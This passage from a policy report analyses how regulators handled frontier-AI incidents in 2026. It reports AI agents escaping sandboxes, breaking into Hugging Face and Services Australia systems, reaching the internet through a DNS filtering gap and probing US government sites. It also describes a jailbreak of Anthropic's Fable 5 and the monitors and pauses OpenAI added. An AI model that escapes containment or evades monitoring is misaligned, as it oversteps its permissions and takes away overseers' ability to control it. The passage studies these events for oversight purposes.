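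The Privacy Act requires an organization to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. Here that duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data. If OpenAI's account is right, the breach involved no personal information. The Act would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken in.

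Australia could also use its consumer law, which prohibits misleading conduct in business. Penalties for false claims about a service can reach A$50 million or more. The competition and consumer regulator could investigate whether OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring misled Australian customers, as California alleges in its own case. The regulator would have to find customers for whom those assurances mattered, and it could not use the law to punish the break-in itself.

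The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. No Australian police force or regulator appears to have announced a charge or penalty over the breach by early December.

### Australia's plans for a new law

In 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

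The Medicare breach has strengthened the Labor government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027. It does not appear to have published a draft. The tabled emails suggest that two modest provisions would have helped: a deadline for developers to tell the victim once they learn of a break-in, and a government contact who receives such reports at any hour. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. To do that, the law would have to require developers to monitor agents with internet access as they run, so that break-ins aren't discovered later in old records.

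### Whether the specialist regulator was faster

Supporters of dedicated regulators often expect them to act sooner than officials who must adapt older laws. The table shows the number of days from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly identified its models as the Hugging Face attackers, to each authority's first publicly known demands.

| Authority | Demand | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI, announced 24 August | 34 |
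| EU AI Office | General requests to more than 30 companies, 24 August | 34 |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI, 30 September | 71 |
| EU AI Office | Specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by 9 October | 80 |
| FTC | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, 14 October | 85 |

These dates do not support the claim. Alabama used an ordinary consumer-protection statute and announced a subpoena about the breach the same day the AI Office sent its general questionnaire. California had sued OpenAI by 16 November, while the Commission had not opened a formal investigation as of 6 December.

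The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which could not compel answers until 2 August and sent its first requests 22 days later. An American attorney general can also start a case with less internal consultation than the Commission normally needs. Even if an attorney general issues a subpoena sooner, the Commission could still finish first because it can impose a fine without waiting for a trial. However, its Digital Services Act case on Grok has been open since January without a decision.

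The AI Act's clearer advantage was in helping regulators learn about incidents. OpenAI had a legal reason to tell the AI Office about Hugging Face, and the office had staff whose job was to receive such reports. In Australia, the company sent its warning to a public inbox. If Australia had enforced the Code's five-day deadline and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, at least 24 days earlier than it did. The advantage may be limited, though, because OpenAI filed no formal report in the RubyGems case even though Europe had a reporting duty.

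### The argument that the Act delays releases in Europe

Critics of the AI Act argue that its powers will make companies release models later in Europe, or not at all. The concern is reasonable, because a company that fears a recall or a fine of 3% of its turnover may launch elsewhere first, and European hospitals, researchers and software firms would have to wait. A delay could also weaken security if attackers elsewhere had a model that European defenders lacked.

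Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, but the best-known cases involved laws other than the AI Act. In 2024, Meta held back Llama models that could process images, after a dispute about using Europeans' data for training. Apple delayed its iPhone AI features in the EU that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Article 55's duties had not yet begun, so neither case shows what effect they would have.

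Anthropic's Mythos is a more recent example of limited access. In May 2026, Commission officials planned to ask the company to make the model available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The report did not attribute the lack of access to the AI Act, and Anthropic had restricted the model elsewhere too because of its hacking ability. There appears to be no public evidence that the Act has delayed a particular frontier model.

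The Act also does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. In some cases, the Code lets a company submit the full model report up to 15 business days after launch. Companies may still be delaying releases without saying why, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. The clearest restriction on Europeans' access in 2026 came in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop offering two models to users abroad.

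## Federal orders, voluntary commitments and the effort to override state law

The US Commerce Department issued the June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, and it took effect the same day. Otherwise, the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises from AI companies while trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. If that effort succeeds, state attorneys general could lose some of the powers they rely on in their cases.

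### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

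The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

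Commerce relied on national security powers rather than enforcing Anthropic's safety policy, so it did not have to show that anyone had been misled. An attorney general would have struggled to build a deception case on these facts. Anthropic had said at launch that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible, so the discovery of a narrow one did not make its statements false.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

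Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

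Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The ban also covered Canadians and Germans, which makes that regulation an odd basis for it.

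A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

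Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

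Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court ruled on the argument.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce allowed a set of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

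By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's conditions went beyond the classifier. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with those it found, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised government testers earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

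An executive order of 2 June had already directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models up to 30 days before release. After the letter to Anthropic, a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the scheme was. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

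Commerce could act quickly because it skipped most of the checks that slow a lawsuit. It held no hearing, and Kessler said it did not need the interagency review required for ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

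Export controls would also do little to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face breach. They restrict who may receive a technology, so a similar order would not stop a company's American employees from testing a model in a faulty sandbox.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

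- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

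The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports them. The December list names SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and its power to delay a model |
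| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | How ambitious the roadmap is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Whether the meeting happens on time, since the promise is only to "aim" for it |

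A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, even if the auditor did not see a model until the summer. The auditor might also rely on what the company told it, as PwC did with Facebook. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers such self-regulation in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

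The board committee may matter more than the auditor. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An internal team can't do much about a warning that executives ignore. If the team reports directly to a committee of independent directors, the committee could at least ask why nobody had acted on the warning.

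The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start". The accord's text says that legislators may eventually turn the measures into law.

### Enforcing the accord as a public statement

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can violate consumer-protection law if it misleads people about what it is doing. Missing the 31 December deadline would probably not be deceptive if the company had sincerely intended to meet it. But the company would be making a false claim about a present fact if it told business customers in February that an independent auditor had verified its controls when the auditor had not started.

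The FTC has used this approach before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over what it had told users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry group's code. The code was voluntary, but the FTC could test whether Google's claim to follow it was true. The FTC could seek a penalty only because Google was already under a consent order. If a company made a first false claim about the accord, a state such as California could seek a penalty, but the FTC normally could not.

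Companies could reasonably argue that the accord itself is a promise to the president rather than an advertisement. The argument would weaken each time a company cited the accord on a sales page or in a letter to parents. A large developer that copied the pledges into its SB 53 framework would also give California a direct way to enforce them.

Audits could help enforcers even if the auditors have no power. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's monitoring misses a third of simulated escapes, and the company keeps telling customers that it watches its agents constantly. A state that subpoenaed the report would have evidence that the statement was false and that the company knew it. That risk might lead a company to ask for a narrower audit, or have its lawyers commission the audit so that it can claim legal privilege.

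It is uncertain whether the FTC would bring such a case. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting that produced the December deadlines, but Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and not the FTC. State attorneys general do not need the White House's permission to bring a case, so the accord may be easier to enforce under state law than under federal law.

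### What preemption requires

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also override state law expressly, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. If Congress gave AI companies 30 days to report an incident and prohibited states from setting any other deadline, California could no longer enforce its 15-day rule. If Congress set the 30-day deadline without mentioning state law, a company could comply with both rules by reporting within 15 days, and California's rule would probably survive.

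A president cannot override a state law by signing an order alone. That power has to come from the Constitution, from Congress, or from a federal agency acting under authority Congress gave it. The White House accord therefore has no effect on SB 53, and a company cannot defend itself in a California court by showing that it kept its promises to Trump.

### The attempts in Congress and the 2025 executive order

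In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It could not repeal any state law, so it told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

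- the Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and deny the states that had them some of the money in a $42 billion broadband programme;
- the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules;
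- the FTC had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

The task force's legal arguments vary in strength. It can argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law makes that argument hard to win when a law treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. It can also argue that existing federal rules displace the state laws, but that requires a federal rule that conflicts with them, and few federal rules govern frontier models. The FTC theory has a similar weakness, since state consumer laws have operated alongside Section 5 for decades and a policy statement does not bind the courts.

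Free speech may be a better argument against laws that require companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. Opponents of SB 53 could argue that requiring a safety framework is similar. California could answer that the results of a hacking test are facts about a product, not opinions on a political controversy.

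In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. Colorado's legislators replaced the law the following month, which left the wider dispute about state AI rules largely untested. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53.

In March 2026, the White House also recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over a bill and that Trump still opposed federal safety legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

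### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws and did not require model evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

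Anthropic's experience in June helps explain why it wanted a judge involved. If the draft had been law and the only way to block a model, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence about Fable 5 in court. If Anthropic was right that older models could do the same things, the government would probably have lost. A court hearing would also protect a company from officials who dislike its politics, which concerned Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War.

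But the word "imminent" makes the test very strict. If evaluators find that a new model can take over a power grid's control systems, but nobody has evidence that a particular group plans to use it that way, the risk may be grave without being imminent. By the time it is imminent, attackers may already have the model. A court could instead ask whether a catastrophe was reasonably likely if the company released the model with its current safeguards. The government would still have to prove that likelihood, but it would not have to wait for evidence of a planned attack.

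The clause on state law was also unclear. Anthropic acknowledged that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Which state powers would survive

The table compares what each measure would take from the states with what it would leave them.

| Measure | State powers it would remove | State powers that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 (failed) | Enforcement of most AI-specific rules for ten years, probably including SB 53 | Criminal laws, and general laws that treat AI like comparable technology |
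| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it relies on lawsuits and funding | All of them, unless a court, Congress or an authorised agency overrides a law |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Rules on AI development; penalties on developers for other people's crimes | General laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | All of them |
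| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some AI laws | Unclear until Anthropic rewrites the clause |

If Congress adopted the March recommendations, attorneys general could continue much of their current work. Virginia could still sue over false claims about Grok's safety, and charity law would still support California's agreement with OpenAI. SB 53 would be at serious risk of being overridden because it regulates how companies develop frontier models. Florida's criminal investigation would also be at risk because it seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for a gunman's crime.

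Some cases would fall between the two groups. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on general unfair-competition and nuisance law, but he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI could argue that such an order would amount to regulating AI development. Bonta could reply that nuisance law still applies to a factory that makes a new kind of machine. Congress could avoid years of litigation by saying whether the exception for general laws covers court orders as well as penalties.

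Overriding SB 53 would also indirectly weaken consumer-protection cases. Without the law's publication requirements, companies could disclose less, leaving attorneys general with fewer statements to compare with the companies' conduct.

### The arguments over one national rule

Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. A frontier model is the same product in every state, but from January, a developer that loses control of one may have to meet different reporting deadlines in New York and California. Twenty more states could add their own deadlines and definitions, and engineers might spend the first day after an agent escapes helping lawyers fill in forms instead of containing it. National security is also a federal responsibility, and state legislatures cannot see classified evidence about foreign attacks.

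The laws that now govern frontier safety impose a smaller burden than this suggests. SB 53's most demanding duties apply only to large companies, which can afford compliance staff, and New York's law closely resembles California's. Companies that help write a single national rule also have an obvious interest in what it contains. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions.

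Attorneys general from both parties have opposed a broad override. Forty wrote to Congress against the House moratorium in May 2025, and 36 wrote again that November. They argued that states were responding to harms such as deepfakes, scams and chatbots that endanger children, and that Congress should not remove state protections without adequately replacing them. Events in 2026 support their argument, since states brought most of the public cases against AI companies and the federal government's main safety agreement had no penalty.

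That is a strong argument against removing state law before writing federal rules, but a weaker one against a federal statute with real duties, since having a different incident form in each state would not make anyone safer. Congress could set one national standard for testing and reporting, let state attorneys general enforce it alongside a federal agency, and leave general consumer law in place. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, already does something similar by overriding inconsistent state rules but letting state attorneys general sue under the federal ones.

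## How long enforcement takes compared with model releases

Investigations and lawsuits take months or years, and AI companies replace their models faster than that. By the time an official has gathered evidence about a model, the company may have withdrawn it and rewritten the policy that governed it.

The table compares the main cases with OpenAI's flagship releases, meaning the most capable general-purpose model OpenAI offered at the time. For 2025, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, on the website headlessmode, dates GPT-5 to 7 August, GPT-5.1 to 12 November and GPT-5.2 to 11 December. The Grok case has no release count because it concerns an image-editing function that xAI could change without releasing a new model.

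| Case | Event | First official demand | Government lawsuit | Binding result by early December 2026 | OpenAI flagships since the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Plan published, December 2024 | Safety letter, 5 September 2025 | None | Agreement, 27 October 2025 | None between the letter and the agreement |
| Florida State shooting | 17 April 2025 | Subpoenas, April 2026 | Florida, 1 June 2026 | None | 8 |
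| ChatGPT and children | Press reports, by August 2025 | Letter, 25 August 2025; subpoena, 12 June 2026 | Eight states, 14 October 2026 | None | 7 |
| Grok's sexualised images | December 2025 | Ofcom, 5 January 2026 | Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | None | Not counted |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | None made public | None | None | 5 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 10 February 2026 | Ministers' meeting, 24 February 2026 | British Columbia, by October 2026 | None; OpenAI made voluntary promises | 5 |
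| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | Preservation letter, 3 August 2026 | California, 16 November 2026 | None | 2 |

Only the review of OpenAI's restructuring produced a binding result. It took about a year, but the attorneys general obtained the safety terms 52 days after writing to OpenAI's board. They could move quickly because OpenAI wanted to close a deal that they might challenge in court. The Commerce Department acted faster, cutting off Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after release, but it used export controls and was not enforcing a safety policy. In both cases, the company had to satisfy officials before it could go ahead. In the other cases, officials wait for documents while the company keeps releasing models.

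### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, release by release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*), and the Midas Project's complaint was public by 10 February. GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March, 23 days after 10 February, according to Nolan's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026). If OpenAI's note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card did change its framework, the company still had two days to publish the new version when GPT-5.4 came out.

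GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came next. KQED reported that on 21 July OpenAI named Sol as one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach and described another as "pre-release", which suggests Sol was already on sale. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, so anyone complaining about a later model had two documents to compare with the company's conduct.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 205 days after the complaint, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about 280 days after it. By then, the company had released five flagship models in roughly 40 weeks, or one every eight weeks. California announced no investigation or lawsuit over the complaint during that time.

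Counting every model would make the gap look wider. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant two days before GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026). For the ten weeks between the two Astra models, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber.

In February, OpenAI reviewed employees' use of Codex only after the fact and could not step in. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required closer monitoring of models at least as capable as Sol. The rule covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and evaluations with tools. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behavior. If they cannot rule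 out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

If a judge ordered OpenAI in December to add safeguards against misalignment, those safeguards might therefore be close to what the company already had. A lawsuit could still lead to a penalty for OpenAI's conduct in February. It could also settle what the disputed wording means, which would still be useful because OpenAI does not appear to have replaced that wording.

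The states' case against Meta took almost five years from investigation to settlement, which suggests that enforcement against AI companies could also take years. If OpenAI released a flagship model every eight weeks, it would release about 30 in that time.

### What happens to a case when the model changes

A company can answer a request for an injunction with test results from its newest model. If OpenAI did so in Florida's case over the retired GPT-4o, Florida would have to show that the newer model has the same fault or that OpenAI still makes release decisions the way it did for GPT-4o.

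Safety policies change almost as quickly as models. A new version does not excuse a breach of an earlier one, but a judge may see little point in ordering a company to follow a policy it has replaced.

The harm may be hard to reproduce. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and its answers depend on hidden instructions, filters and sometimes the user's earlier conversations. To repeat a conversation from 2025, an expert would need the old model and the instructions, filters and user history from that time.

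Reproducing the Hugging Face attack would be harder. The main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Its agents used an internal service for software components to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems. An outside expert could test how the escape happened only if OpenAI supplied the model and a copy of the old network.

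Delay sometimes helps the enforcer because more evidence can emerge. California's complaint about the July breach also cites incidents that became known later. Similar failures in several models are better evidence of careless management than a single failure, which a company can dismiss as bad luck.

### What shortens the gap

A preservation demand is the least burdensome remedy. Fifteen attorneys general sent theirs 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. In an AI case, the demand should cover the model's weights, hidden instructions, filter settings and logs as well as emails. Lack of storage space is a poor reason to refuse, because a model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Security is a better objection, because someone could steal the extra copy of a dangerous model.

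Courts and agencies can also write orders that still apply after a model is replaced. An order to fix GPT-5.3-Codex would have been out of date within a month, but an order covering any OpenAI model that can run commands without a person's approval would probably have applied to all of that model's five successors. Consent orders that regulate how a company approves products already work this way.

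Duties due before release save enforcers even more time, because a company missing a required document is in breach on the day of release. SB 53's transparency report is one such duty, so the Midas Project needed no subpoena for its September complaint. The EU's code of practice sometimes lets a company report about three weeks after launch, which is more than a third of the average time between OpenAI's flagship releases in 2026.

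Temporary injunctions are meant for cases that cannot wait for a trial, but courts do not always rule on requests for them quickly. By 5 December, Florida's motion had gone 68 days without a public ruling, and OpenAI had released another flagship model in the meantime. A judge might rule faster if Florida asked only to postpone one launch, planned for the following week, until an outside laboratory had finished testing the model. The judge would then have a clear deadline and a much smaller question to decide.

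### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then restored each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August 2026, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

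OpenAI gave two main reasons: the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It added that rapid progress in its own research had made the work more urgent. It did not mention a regulator or a lawsuit. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring included in the new safeguards added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which matches web addresses to computers, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) by the news agency IANS. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the structured argument for why the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not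 access the live internet".

The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reported. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 23 October, it said training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

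On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

On 18 November, OpenAI described its new release reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to everyday use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, whose powers the 2025 agreements protect, oversees these decisions. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI attributed the stricter requirements to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has also built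 a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which would have helped on 20 September.

### Whether legal pressure caused the changes

The dates suggest that the incidents, rather than legal pressure, prompted OpenAI to act. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the July breach, before the 15 attorneys general wrote to the company in August. It stopped the September training run on the day the agent got out. Florida filed its motion to halt new models eight days later, on the day OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. California served its subpoena on 30 September, one day before the pause ended. OpenAI's repairs also addressed the faults themselves, closing the gap in its filters and adding two independent barriers. Its engineers would have had good reason to make these changes even if nobody had threatened to sue.

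OpenAI's silence about regulators is weaker evidence, because a company that credits a subpoena for a safety measure may be asked why it did not act sooner. By late September, OpenAI already faced Florida's lawsuit, the states' joint subpoena and California's investigation, and lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked the company's caution to employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Demand for Astra had also left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free computing power for customers, so the shortage may have made a pause easier to accept.

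Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but the company argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had both the more serious incident and more legal trouble, so either could explain why it paused when Anthropic did not.

The incidents probably caused the pauses, while legal pressure may have influenced how fully OpenAI explained them. There is clearer evidence that officials prompted narrower changes, such as X's age checks and the filter Anthropic added to Fable 5. No public evidence shows that an investigation or lawsuit delayed an OpenAI model.

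Releases did not slow much either. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, while the three flagships before it, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, came out just under nine weeks apart on average. One longer interval is too little to show a trend.

### Weakened promises to pause

Early safety frameworks commonly included a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appeared before the safeguards were ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The institute's expert reviewers called this moving the goalposts. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023,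 so readers may want to check its finding against the frameworks.

The finding clearly holds for Anthropic, which replaced its commitment to pause with a looser policy. The institute advises Anthropic to reverse that change and urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". It could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval. Its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta do not mention pauses, which suggests it considered the problem less central there.

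OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still requires OpenAI to halt at the Critical threshold, but it also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the easiest document to enforce, leaves out the promise to halt.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's pauses. Those pauses show that a company with a qualified promise may still stop when it is alarmed. But OpenAI decided when to stop, which work to exempt and when to restart. A firm written promise would let an outsider argue that the company had restarted too soon.

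### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer and vaguer ones. The objection to enforcement is that it punishes the companies that make the clearest commitments.

No AI company appears to have made the full argument in court, but OpenAI came close when it complained that California had singled it out for a problem common to all the major laboratories. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who wants stricter enforcement, told Nolan that SB 53 accepts a plan "of your choice". That makes the argument plausible, because a cautious lawyer would recommend a plan that is easy to follow.

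OpenAI's use of two documents is the best evidence that this is happening. OpenAI's announcement of the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), its statutory document, describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". According to its introduction, the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about internal use, and OpenAI published this narrower framework less than four months after that complaint.

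That timing proves little, because OpenAI needed a document for California and the EU whether or not anyone had complained. The weakened promises to pause are also poor evidence. Anthropic blamed competition for its change, and a company that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to drop such a promise even if nobody can sue over it. So far, regulation seems to have produced longer frameworks without making their promises much firmer. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

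### Whether companies disclose less

Enforcement could discourage companies from disclosing safety problems, because California built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own publications. KQED noted in July that no law required companies to tell the public when a model escaped, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

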